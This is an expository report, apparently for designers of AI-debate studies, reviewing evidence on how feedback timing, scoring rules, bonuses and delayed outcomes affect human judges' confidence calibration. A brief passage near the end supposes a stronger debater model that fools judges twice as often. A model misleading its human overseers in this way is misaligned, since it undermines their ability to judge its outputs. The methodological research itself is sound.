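An experiment by Pharmer comes close to the comparison a designer would want, between feedback after each answer and feedback after a round. Eighty-one people read passages from an introductory psychology textbook and answered six questions about them. In one half of the experiment, they saw after each question whether they were right and, if not, the correct answer. In the other half, they saw the same messages one at a time after all six questions. Half of the participants started with each schedule.

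After each half, they predicted how many of the same six questions they would get right on a test a few minutes later.

| Feedback | Correct at first | Predicted on the test | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each answer | 82% | 96% | 89% |
| After all six answers | 80% | 85% | 92% |

People overestimated their scores by 7 points when they got feedback after each answer and underestimated them by 7 when they got it after all six, so the average prediction was equally far off under both schedules. Test scores did not differ significantly between the two, so timing mainly affected what people thought they had learned. On a further set of new questions about the same concepts, however, people scored 78% after delayed feedback and 70% after immediate feedback.

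The first column may help explain the predictions. People who had just looked through all six results predicted a score close to the one they had just seen. Those who had corrected each mistake as they went predicted almost no mistakes. This explanation is a guess, since Pharmer did not test why the predictions differed.

Each person also gave only one number, for a set of six questions whose answers she had already seen, whereas a debate judge gives a number for each new case. So the experiment doesn't show which feedback schedule would make a judge's 90% confidence ratings more accurate. It also doesn't measure resolution, because a single prediction can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

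The evidence that delayed feedback improved learning was also weak. In a second experiment with 114 people, those who waited for feedback scored 95% on the first test, against 90% for those who got it immediately. But the delayed group had already been 11 points ahead on the study questions, which they answered before they got any feedback, so feedback can't have produced that lead. Two days later, the delayed group scored 89% and the immediate group 90%.

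Participants strongly preferred immediate feedback. In the first experiment, 94% chose it beforehand and 84% still did after trying both schedules. They did not rate either schedule as significantly more demanding. This case, like that of the engineering students, is a reason not to let judges' preferences decide the schedule. However, a designer who needs people to return for five weeks may have to take those preferences into account.

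A direct test would randomly assign debate judges to see the same results either after each debate or after each round. Judges would state a probability for every verdict, and researchers would compare the two groups on later debates without feedback. The researchers would also have to tell both groups the same thing about when the results of those later debates will arrive, because judges who expect to learn within seconds whether they were right may state lower confidence than judges who expect to find out next month.

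### How long a round should be

Until someone runs that test, the length of a round has to be based on how much a summary can reveal. The table shows how much the share of answers a judge gets right varies by chance if she is right 80% of the time.

| Answers in the summary | Standard deviation of the share correct |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 points |
| 20 | 9 points |
| 100 | 4 points |
| 200 | 3 points |

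A summary of six debates is little more informative than a single result. With 20 debates, chance typically shifts a judge's share correct by about 10 points, so overconfidence of that size is hard to detect. Splitting the 20 answers into six confidence levels leaves only three or four in each. A short round therefore provides enough data to compare her average confidence with her share correct, but not enough for a full calibration table.

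The researchers can keep rounds short and still give a judge a useful record by adding up her results. After five rounds of 20 she has 100 answers, enough to see a 10-point error fairly clearly. But the total becomes misleading once she adjusts her confidence in response to feedback. Suppose she said 90% in the first two rounds and 80% in the next three, and was right 80% of the time throughout. Her average confidence is 84%, so the total makes her look 4 points overconfident when she no longer is. The researchers should therefore start a new total whenever she deliberately changes how she uses the scale.

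Summaries can fail even when there are enough answers. Martin and Mandel gave people a report of their over- or underconfidence after each block and found no improvement. Their training was designed to work with hundreds of people, while the 1980 trainees got individual feedback on 200 answers at a time. Nobody has separated the effects of the larger rounds and the personal attention, so a designer who copies only the table of hit rates can't count on the 1980 result.

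## Showing scores and bonuses

A table of hit rates shows a judge how often she was right. If she sees a score or a bonus, she may respond to what her answers earned instead. Suppose she says 70%, turns out to be right, and learns that she earned $1.82 out of a possible $2. She can see that a higher number would have earned more this time. If she therefore says 90% in the next debate, she has changed her stated confidence without changing her opinion of the debaters.

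Researchers can decide separately whether to tell judges that a bonus exists, how it is calculated, and how much each judge has earned so far. For example, researchers might announce the bonus on the first page, explain the formula only to judges who ask, and reveal earnings after the last debate.

### Telling judges that a bonus exists

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let all 192 participants earn a £6 bonus on top of £18.16 for taking part, but told only half of them about it. Each participant answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave a probability, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then gave a second probability. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration.

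However, the bonus had little to do with giving right answers. The researchers would pay it if GPT-3.5, told to imitate a participant's way of asking questions, improved its accuracy on 72 similar questions from 75% to at least 85%. Nobody earned it, though GPT-3.5 reached 84.9% when imitating one participant. A participant who wanted the £6 could hardly tell what to do differently. The experiment therefore shows that people may ignore a bonus when they can't easily tell how to earn it, but not that they would ignore $2 for each correct verdict.

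In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a much more direct reward. Their raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Those in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The analysis covered the sentences for which an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Raters working without AI assistance got 67.3% of these right without the bonus and 68.9% with it, and the difference was not significant.

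The bonus didn't raise overall accuracy among raters who had AI assistance either. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and the evidence it selected were right 73.3% of the time without a bonus and 72.4% with one. But raters worked more slowly when a bonus was available, so they seem to have noticed it.

The accuracy of unassisted raters did rise, from 61.4% to 67.1%, on sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that these sentences were harder and that the bonus helped people with them. But the result was only just significant ($p = 0.049$), and it was one of several such comparisons. Since overall accuracy rose by less than 2 points, accuracy on the other sentences can't have improved much, and may have fallen slightly.

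The 80% threshold may have been too high to motivate many of these raters. The average participant in this set of experiments rated about 36 sentences, and would need to get at least 29 right to reach the threshold. A rater who is right 67% of the time has only a 6% chance of doing that. If she works harder and is right 69% of the time, her chance rises to 9%, so the extra effort earns her, on average, about 3% of an hour's pay. If she is right 67% of the time but stops after six sentences, she has a 36% chance of reaching the threshold by luck, so the rule also rewards doing less work.

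Neither a threshold like this nor a flat $2 for each correct answer is a strictly proper scoring rule. Both depend only on whether answers are right or wrong, so judges have no reason to report their confidence carefully. Jain and colleagues asked for confidence on a four-step scale from "not at all" to "completely", but did not use it in their analysis. Even if they had, the bonus would not have rewarded judges for distinguishing "mostly" from "completely".

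### Telling judges how the bonus works

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence, but when researchers pay judges according to the score, the judges' attitude to risk also affects the confidence they report.

Suppose researchers pay $8 multiplied by one minus the Brier penalty, and a judge believes her answer has an 80% chance of being right. If she reports 80%, she gets $7.68 when she is right and $2.88 when she is wrong. Reporting a number closer to 50% lowers her average pay but brings the two amounts closer together. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay, a common way to model risk aversion, she does best by reporting about 74%, which understates her confidence to the researchers.

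Hossain and Okui proposed the *binarized scoring rule* in 2013 to remove this problem. It pays a fixed prize or nothing, and the judge's report determines only her chance of winning. If she says $r$, she wins with probability

$$1-(1-r)^2 \ \text{ if she is right}, \qquad 1-r^2 \ \text{ if she is wrong}.$$

Her chance of winning is therefore one minus her Brier penalty. Because she receives either the prize or nothing, she can't accept a lower average payment in return for a safer one, so anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should want the highest overall chance of winning. The table shows the chances for a judge who believes she is 80% likely to be right.

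| She says | Chance of the prize if right | Chance if wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A judge has the best chance of winning the prize if she reports her true belief, but the advantage is small. If she believes 80% and says 70%, her overall chance falls by one percentage point, worth an average of 8 cents on an $8 prize. The table may make saying 70% look attractive, because it shows her chance falling by 5 points if she is right and rising by 15 points if she is wrong. Understating her confidence looks even better at the top of the scale. If she believes 99% and says 89%, her chance rises from 2% to 21% if she is wrong and falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if she is right.

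Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people who see these numbers report more honestly. To recognise a dishonest report, they needed to know what each person believed, so they supplied the belief. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked either a red urn or a blue urn. Participants saw the chance that it had picked the red one, for example 8 in 10, and then had to say how likely red was. They could simply copy the number. (They made two more guesses in each round after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn.)

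All participants learned that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning $8, but the groups differed in what else they saw. In the Information treatment, the screen showed the chance of winning with each urn for whatever number a participant was considering. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The No-Information group saw no chances. A Description group read how two random numbers would decide the prize, but saw no worked figures. The Feedback group started with the same instructions as the No-Information group, but after each round saw the chance of winning that each guess had earned.

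| Treatment | All false reports | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Information with calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No-Information | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

A report was false if it differed from the number the participant had just read. In the Information treatment, the average false report was off by about 17 points, and 85% of participants made at least one. When the stated chance was not 50%, just over half of the false reports fell between that chance and 50%, and about a third fell between it and the nearer end of the scale. In the No-Information treatment, false reports did not tend towards 50%.

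Some participants explained their reasoning afterwards. One kept the first guess at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". A guess of 50% does give a 75% chance of winning, but when the stated chance was 80%, reporting it would have raised the chance of winning to 84%.

The calculator results suggest that part of the problem is arithmetic. With a calculator to combine the two chances, people no longer leaned towards the middle. They still made many false reports, and the overall drop in these from 41.5% to 32.5% was not statistically significant. To test whether people wanted the best overall chance, Danz and colleagues offered 162 participants the same pairs of chances as plain lotteries, without asking for a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance. When one lottery had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a more even pair.

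Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the results. People who were more cautious in a separate set of gambles were no more likely to misreport or to lean towards 50%. Danz and colleagues also tested the older rule, which pays the quadratic score directly. Showing people the incentives increased false reports under this rule too, particularly when the stated chance was not 50% (39.2% against 25.6%), and attitudes to risk again did not predict who misreported. The researchers acknowledge that risk aversion could still have contributed, but a designer can't assume that the binarized rule will fix the problem.

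In a review two years later, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the same team (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) concluded more broadly that the most popular ways to pay people for their beliefs discourage them from reporting truthfully.

The Description treatment looks like a reasonable compromise for a study with human judges. Its false-report rate was close to that of the No-Information group, and participants could still read how the researchers would decide the prize. Withholding the rule completely gave slightly fewer false reports, but Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable asking people to respond to incentives they can't see. They offered the No-Information group the full rule on request at the end, and only one of the 60 participants asked for it.

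### What changes when nobody supplies the probability

The urn experiment is good evidence that a display can distort what people report, but weaker evidence about how much it would distort a debate judge's reported confidence. In the urn task, the right number was already on the screen, so taking more care couldn't improve the answer much. A debate judge has to read the arguments and form a belief first. A bonus might make her read more carefully, even if its formula then leads her to misreport what she concluded.

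A debate judge also wouldn't know her own belief to the nearest point. Someone who has just read "8 in 10" has to ignore that number to report 70%. A judge who feels fairly sure may find 70% and 80% equally acceptable, so a small incentive could move her more easily. The 41.5% rate can't be applied to debates, where the rate could be higher or lower.

The later guesses in each round are a little more like judging, because participants had to update the stated chance after seeing one or two balls. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, people in the Information group said exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% in the No-Information group. So the display still affected people's answers when they had to work them out themselves.

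Danz and colleagues then repeated a study by Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition, in which nobody tells participants the probability they are estimating. Participants added two-digit numbers under a time limit and later estimated their chance of having come first in a group of four. Some saw the exact chance of winning a $4 prize for each possible estimate, and the others did not. Without these figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and not significant.

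The original study had also found men more confident, so the researchers conclude that the display hid a real difference. That would be a problem for anyone comparing the confidence of two groups of judges, or of the same judges in debate and consultancy. If everyone moves towards 50%, confidence will fall most in the condition that produced the stronger beliefs. But the replication analysed only 142 people, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 8 points for the 11-point difference between the two gaps. Chance could have produced that difference, so the urn results remain the stronger evidence.

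### When judges think certainty pays best

Debate judges have made the opposite mistake to the people with the urns, moving towards the end of the scale rather than towards 50%. Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score during training. Judges often concluded that they would earn most by stating maximum confidence, and the researchers removed the score. Both groups faced the same kind of rule, under which an honest report earns the highest expected score.

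This may be partly because of when people see the numbers. A judge who sees both possible payments before she answers can compare them, and the poor payment for a wrong answer stands out. After a debate, she sees only the result. If she was right, a higher number would have scored better. A judge who is right in 88% of debates will get that lesson 88% of the time and the opposite lesson the other 12%. She loses more when she is wrong, so honesty still scores better on average, but to notice this she has to weigh a few large losses against many small gains.

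Overconfidence also raises a judge's penalty very little. If she is right 88% of the time and always says 95%, her mean Brier penalty is only 0.005 higher than if she had always said 88%.

The Feedback treatment in the urn experiment fits this explanation better than its authors' own summary suggests. False reports became more common as participants saw what their guesses had earned, and they reached the level of the Information treatment within four rounds. Danz and colleagues describe this as growing bias towards the centre. Their breakdown of the reports on chances other than 50% gives a different picture:

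| Direction of false reports | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Towards 50% | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| Towards the nearer end of the scale | 15.4% | 27.5% |
| Past 50%, on the wrong side | 1.5% | 4.3% |

By the end, false reports towards the nearer end of the scale were about three times as common as false reports towards 50%. So people who learned the incentives from their own results mostly exaggerated, while people who saw both payments beforehand mostly hedged. Each column has only about 70 reports, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this contrast. Still, it means a designer can't correct for the display by adjusting every judge's confidence upwards.

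The No-Information group also learned after each round which urn the computer had picked, but its false reports did not increase over time. They did increase in the Feedback group, where people also saw their scores. The Feedback group's final rate of false reports was higher than the No-Information group's overall rate, though the difference was not quite significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.06$). A researcher who wants judges to learn from correct answers could therefore show the answers without the points.

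Removing the points may not reduce learning much. People remained miscalibrated both in Martin and Mandel's study, where they received a score for every answer, and in the New York debates, where scores were displayed. However, neither study isolated the effect of showing scores.

### Showing how much a judge has earned so far

A judge who knows the bonus rule can use a running total to see where she stands. Under a threshold bonus, she may find that her remaining answers can't change whether she gets it. Suppose she needs 24 correct answers out of 30. If she sees that she got only 8 of the first 15 right, she knows she can't reach 24 even with a perfect second half. If she sees 24 correct answers after 26 debates, she has already earned the bonus and can rush the last four without losing it.

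Researchers might try to solve this by setting the threshold on the Brier score, so that confidence counts. The bonus still wouldn't be proper. Say a judge earns it if her mean Brier penalty over ten debates is 0.15 or lower, which allows her a total of 1.50. In the last debate she believes that answer A has a 70% chance. An honest report would cost her 0.09 if A is correct and 0.49 if it isn't. What she should say depends on her total so far:

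- If her total is 1.45, she can afford only another 0.05. An honest 70% loses her the bonus whatever happens. By saying 90%, she gives herself a 70% chance of getting it.
- If her total is 1.20, she can afford another 0.30. An honest 70% wins her the bonus only if A is correct. By saying 50%, she adds exactly 0.25 and wins for certain.

A judge who is behind reports 90%, while one who is ahead reports 50%, even though they hold the same belief. A judge who didn't know her total couldn't tell as precisely how much to exaggerate, though she might still guess. Hiding the total reduces the problem, and paying in proportion to the score removes the threshold that causes it.

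Frequent totals can also affect a judge through *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Many displays set the score so that saying 50% earns zero points, for example by subtracting the Brier penalty from 0.25. A judge who says 80% then gains 0.21 points when she is right and loses 0.39 when she is wrong. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and a lost point hurts twice as much as a gained point pleases her. If she reacts to each debate separately, she maximizes her average satisfaction by saying 67% instead of 80%.

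Suppose she sees only her total after 20 debates. If she reports honestly, her chance of finishing below zero is about 3%, so fear of a loss gives her little reason to understate her confidence. Economists call the stronger reaction to frequent results *myopic loss aversion*. The factor of two is an assumption. Danz and colleagues measured attitudes to risk, not to losses, and their Feedback group saw chances of winning, which can't fall below zero, so their experiment can't show how large this effect would be among judges. A designer can easily avoid the risk by starting the scale at zero for the worst possible answer or by leaving the total off the screen.

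Updating a judge's score or bonus total after each debate reveals which answers were right, so researchers who withhold outcome feedback also have to hide the total or update it only after several debates.

### Paying for one item at the end

Researchers can keep a bonus without paying for every answer. Danz and colleagues paid each participant for two of 30 guesses, one from each of two rounds. In a debate study, researchers could pick one debate at random after a judge has finished and pay her according to her report on it.

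If a judge can't know which debate will determine her bonus, she should treat each one as if it were the only one. She can't make up for a risky report in one debate with a cautious report in another, because the researchers never add the two together. She also won't become more careless after earning enough, since she has earned nothing yet. This works only if the researchers keep the draw secret until the end. If she learned halfway through that they had picked debate 7, the bonus would give her no reason to try in any other debate.

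Drawing one debate at random also lets researchers offer a larger bonus for the same expected cost. Instead of paying a judge $2 for each correct answer across 20 debates, they could pay her $40 if she was right in the debate they drew. A judge with 80% accuracy expects $32 either way. But if she is paid for every debate, her total has a standard deviation of about $3.60, while the single draw gives her an 80% chance of $40 and a 20% chance of nothing. She may resent getting nothing after several weeks of good work, so researchers should pay a fair fixed wage and keep the drawn bonus as an extra.

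Random payment doesn't make each report matter more on average. In the urn experiment, saying 70% instead of 80% cost 8 cents if that guess counted, but each guess had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting, so the expected cost was about half a cent. Raising the prize increases this cost slowly, because the quadratic rule penalizes small misreports lightly. To make the expected cost of a 10-point misreport 50 cents per debate, researchers would have to offer a $50 prize for every debate, or a $1,000 prize for one randomly chosen debate in 20.

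For this reason, Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise beliefs with simpler and stronger incentives. Niederle and Vesterlund, for example, originally paid people $1 for correctly guessing their rank, without asking for a probability. In a debate study, researchers may only need to know which verdicts to send to an expert. They could ask whether the judge is more or less than 75% sure and reward that choice, rather than pay judges to distinguish 81% from 84%. This doesn't produce a detailed calibration curve, so it suits labelling better than a study of confidence.

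A judge also learns very little about her record from a single draw, since she sees one result at most. She learns even less if the researchers use the binarized rule for the drawn debate. A judge who said 50% has a 75% chance of winning whether she was right or wrong, so she learns nothing about that answer from the payment.

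## When the truth arrives late or never

Researchers who pay a judge for a single debate still need to know which answer was correct. For many judgments, nobody knows the correct answer yet. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by December has to wait for the signing or the deadline to learn what happened. Someone who judges whether a research plan would work may never find out, because researchers might never carry it out.

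Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, anywhere from a day to more than a year later. Forecasting is therefore the best-studied case of late feedback, and the wait is shortest in weather forecasting.

### Why weather forecasters became the standard example

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Meteorologists call calibration *reliability*, and *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concluded from American programs that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily temperature extremes. *Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide to decision-making, lists only three well-calibrated groups: weather forecasters, bridge players and superforecasters, who are the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments.

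A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow learns a day later whether it rained, and the result is hard to dispute. If she gives that forecast 40 times a year, she has 200 results after five years, and chance moves the share of rainy days among them by only about 3 percentage points.

Prompt results on similar events could well explain weather forecasters' good calibration, but there are other possible explanations. The forecasters typically had several years of experience with probabilities when researchers studied them. The weather service also came to produce statistical probability forecasts for many variables, and a forecaster who starts from a well-calibrated number needs less feedback to give a well-calibrated forecast. The football forecasters studied by Benson and Önkal also got weekly results on similar events, but benefited very little.

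Comparing forecasters before and after they receive feedback doesn't fully solve this. In *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, Murphy (1985) describes how he and Harald Daan compared the first and second years of an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. By the second year, forecasters have had more feedback, but they also have more experience and face different weather. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need a second group that forecast the same weather over the same two years without feedback.

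### Similar questions and unrelated ones

Weather forecasters repeatedly get results on the same kind of event. In 1988, Gideon Keren instead tested feedback on unrelated general-knowledge questions. As Niu and Harvey describe the study, people got 71% of the questions right and were overconfident, and feedback after each answer didn't reduce their overconfidence.

But feedback doesn't always help, even when the questions are similar. In the same experiment, every item in one task asked people to judge whether a gap was on the left or right of a figure. They were underconfident, and feedback didn't change that either.

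Niu and Harvey review two experiments in which feedback did help when the questions were similar. Winman and Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. With feedback, overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block of questions, and without feedback it remained. Subbotin asked which of two European capitals or countries was larger. Feedback reduced underconfidence on easy pairs but left overconfidence on hard pairs unchanged, and it had no effect when he repeated the experiment with unrelated questions.

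Niu and Harvey conclude that feedback corrects confidence on related questions but not on unrelated ones. Martin and Mandel's much larger experiments are evidence against the claim about related questions, because their questions all compared city populations and feedback still didn't help. Zakay did find that feedback helped on unrelated questions, but in an experiment with ten people per group. So feedback sometimes helps on related questions but is unlikely to help on unrelated ones.

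### Scores that arrive as questions close

Political forecasters wait much longer than weather forecasters to learn whether they were right. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, sponsored tournaments in which university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project was the most successful team. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed the project's first three years, with 2,860 forecasters and 344 questions. Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days and a maximum of 549.

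Each forecaster gave a probability for every possible outcome, and her forecast carried over from day to day until she changed it. Once the outcome was known, the researchers gave each day's forecast a Brier score and averaged the daily scores. After ten questions had closed, they published average scores on a leaderboard and updated it whenever another question closed.

A forecaster can learn little about any one forecast from a score like this. Suppose she says 60% for the first 50 days of a question and 90% for the last 50, and the event happens. Her mean daily squared error is 0.085. Someone who said 71% throughout would get 0.084. The first forecaster can't tell from her score whether she was too cautious early on or just lacked the news that arrived later.

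Early results can also mislead, because some answers arrive sooner than others. One tournament question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. A question like this can close early with a yes, but usually can't close with a no until the deadline. Suppose 100 questions are about whether different events will happen within a year, and 20 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, ten questions have closed, all with a yes, although 80 of the 100 will eventually close with a no.

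| Forecast on every question | Mean Brier score after six months | Mean Brier score after the year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.52 |

A calibrated forecaster's scores look very poor halfway to the deadline, so she may raise her probabilities when she should leave them unchanged. This effect is weaker when questions have different deadlines, as they did in the tournament. Researchers can avoid it by grouping questions with the same deadline and showing no scores from a group until that deadline has passed.

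The researchers could never score some of the forecasts. Seventy-two of the questions were conditional, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device if a UN committee added names to a sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee didn't. Forecasters answered both parts, but the researchers could score only the part whose condition came true, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the other part every time without losing their place on the leaderboard.

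### What three years of forecasts showed

Despite the delays, the forecasters were well calibrated. Their mean confidence was 65.4% and they were right 63.3% of the time. Reviews of earlier research put average overconfidence at about 9 percentage points. Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters of the second and third years out of the analysis, so they don't explain the good calibration.

The researchers had randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of probability training.

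| Condition | Mean confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Forecasters were still overconfident when they claimed certainty. They said an outcome was 100% certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in 84% of those, compared with 90% when they said 95%. The worst of these forecasts came early in the period when a question was open. Moore and colleagues compare making them to swinging for a home run in baseball.

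The researchers also compare their forecasters with meteorologists, whose mean Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13. The tournament forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on the last day. A Brier score also improves with knowledge, and a person forecasting whether something will happen by tomorrow often knows the answer already, so the comparison doesn't isolate calibration.

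Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback from the leaderboard contributed to the forecasters' good calibration, but everyone in the analysis received it, so they had no comparison group. Forecasters with two or three years of experience were also no better calibrated than those with one. The article is less clear about change within a single year. Its results section reports that calibration improved from the start of a tournament year to the end, but its discussion says there was no evidence of improvement over the year and that forecasters were well calibrated from the outset, in which case they can't have learned it from scores that arrived months later.

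### Separating feedback from practice and training

*Developing expert political judgment*, which covers all four years, found no significant gain in accuracy from having taken part in a previous year. In the third year, untrained veterans even had a slightly worse mean Brier score than untrained newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33. (These scores use the version that runs from 0 to 2.)

However, this was not a fair test of a year's feedback. After each year, the researchers moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group, so the remaining veterans were a weaker group. In the third year they also added people from rival teams, so some of the newcomers had probably already spent a year or two forecasting. On the other hand, people chose whether to return, and those who did may have been keener than average.

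Measuring practice by forecasts instead of years mixes its effect with those of newer information and training. In the first three years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. But a forecaster who returns to a question each week can also use that week's news, so her score would improve even if she learned nothing about forecasting. Trained forecasters also updated more often in the first year, making 1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 for those without training.

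The tournaments also gave each person fewer results than a weather forecaster gets. The average participant answered 65 questions. If she spread them evenly over five levels of confidence, she had 13 at each level. At the 70% level, chance alone would move the share she got right by about 13 percentage points. Researchers who want judges to learn from such slow questions need something else to score before the answers arrive.

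### Practice on past cases

When an outcome won't be known for a long time, if ever, researchers can start judges on past cases whose outcomes are known. They choose cases similar to the ones they care about, remove anything that would let judges recall the outcome, collect a judgment and a confidence rating, and then reveal what happened. After enough of these, judges move on to the cases without answers.

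Niu and Harvey tested this procedure with inflation. Participants saw a country's inflation for each year from 2009 to 2018, under a label such as "Country O", and forecast the figure for 2019. They then gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true value. In the first experiment, 46 of the 87 people in the analysis saw the true figure beside their own forecast after each of the first ten countries, and the other 41 didn't. Everyone then forecast inflation for ten more countries without feedback.

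Each cell below gives the average for the first ten countries, then for the last ten. Scatter is the random error that remains after removing a person's general tendency to guess too high or too low.

| Measure | Feedback on first ten | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of inflation, percentage points | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.39 → 0.37 |
| Scatter, percentage points | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
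| Average size of error, percentage points | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Mean confidence | 48.7% → 47.5% | 56.2% → 60.0% |
| Overconfidence | 24 → 24 points | 29 → 38 points |
| Brier score | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.36 |

People who saw the true figures overestimated inflation by about half as much, but their forecasts also became more erratic, so the average error didn't shrink. Niu and Harvey suggest that feedback made inflation look more volatile than these people had assumed, and that these people imitated the volatility in their next forecasts.

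Feedback affected confidence mainly by keeping it from rising. The two groups' overconfidence didn't differ significantly while one of them was seeing answers. They diverged afterwards, when people without feedback became more confident but no more accurate. The group with feedback was still far from calibrated. Its answers were correct about a quarter of the time, and it would have earned a better Brier score, 0.25, by stating 50% confidence for every country.

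The feedback may have been hard to use because it showed the forecast and the actual inflation rate but not whether the forecast was within 20% of the actual rate. Someone who forecast 1.11% when the actual rate was 0.48% had to work out that her forecast fell outside the accepted range, which was only about 0.2 percentage points wide.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often people got feedback. Some saw the true figure after every country, some after every second country and some after every fifth. Others saw averages over the same intervals. Feedback cut overconfidence by 4 or 5 points, and more frequent feedback didn't cut it further. In both experiments, feedback cut overconfidence by roughly the same amount on easy and hard countries, so people had learned to be less sure in general without learning which countries they should be less sure about.

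Past cases are a biased substitute if the world has changed since. These participants learned from 2019 figures that inflation is lower than they expect. They took part between October 2020 and March 2021, shortly before inflation rose sharply in many countries. Applying that lesson to 2022 could have made their forecasts worse.

Debate judges would face a similar risk if they practised on old transcripts. A judge who is right 90% of the time against last year's debaters may learn to report 90% confidence, then keep reporting it against a stronger model that fools her twice as often. Researchers can also bias the practice set by picking cases they remember for their surprising outcomes, which would teach judges to distrust good evidence.

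### Scoring judges against each other

If no past case is close enough, researchers can compare a judge with other people. They collect everyone's probabilities privately, leave out the judge's own, average the rest into a consensus $c$, and treat $c$ as the chance that the answer is true. If she reports $r$, her score is

$$c(1-r)^2 + (1-c)r^2 = c(1-c) + (r-c)^2 .$$

This is the expected Brier penalty with the consensus in place of her own belief, so she does best by reporting what she expects the consensus to be. If she believes 80% but expects the others to average 60%, she gets the best expected score by reporting 60%.

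A *later* consensus is safer. Suppose researchers score the judge against the forecasts the group makes a month from now, when it will have everything she knows today plus a month of news. If the group uses that information well, she should expect its forecasts to average out at her own belief, though some will be higher and others lower. Then saying 80% when she believes 80% is also her best report. She gets a score after a month, and researchers can replace it with one based on the actual outcome when the question closes.

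The average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious, though. Suppose five judges start from even odds, each sees an independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Together the evidence justifies about 99%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, but the judges' average is still 70%. A sixth judge who has seen all five pieces and says 95% would get a worse consensus score than if she had said 70%, so she would learn to be underconfident. Moore and colleagues cite work from the same project that corrects for this by pushing the group's average towards 0% or 100%. Researchers who score against a consensus should estimate the size of this correction on questions with known answers, then apply it before scoring.

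No such correction helps if most of the group makes the same mistake. On one of the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used, only 29% of participants found the culprit. A key based on the majority would have marked the other 71% right and the careful readers wrong. Judges would learn to be confident in the argument that fooled them. A shared mistake is most likely when everyone reads the same persuasive debater, and asking more people to read the same debate doesn't reduce the risk.

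Ranking judges against each other has a different weakness, because ranks don't reveal errors that everyone shares, such as all judges being 10 points overconfident. Judges can also be overconfident in their answers while underrating themselves against their peers. In the tournament's second year, forecasters rated their expertise relative to others on a five-point scale, where an unbiased group should average 3. They averaged 2.44, even though they overrated the chance that their forecasts were right. A good rank could have raised their opinion of themselves and made them more overconfident.

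Researchers could also score forecasts against an early sign of the outcome itself, such as whether a bill passes its first vote. Niu and Harvey describe a small study by Ayton and colleagues in which 50 Turkish students forecast the results of 32 English football matches, learned the half-time scores of 19, and forecast again. Seeing the half-time scores changed their forecasts but didn't make them more accurate, with 62.5% right before and 60% right afterwards. The study didn't test whether scoring forecasts against an early sign would teach people how confident to be. A biased early sign would mislead forecasters. If first votes nearly always pass and final votes often fail, a forecaster scored after the first vote will learn to be too sure that bills become law.

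### Mixing in questions with known answers

Judges can also receive true feedback on some of their work if researchers mix items with verified answers among the open ones, without marking them. After a round, the researchers tell each judge how often she was right on the verified items at each level of confidence, and she uses that record to set her confidence on the rest. Crowd-work platforms use such hidden items to check and train workers.

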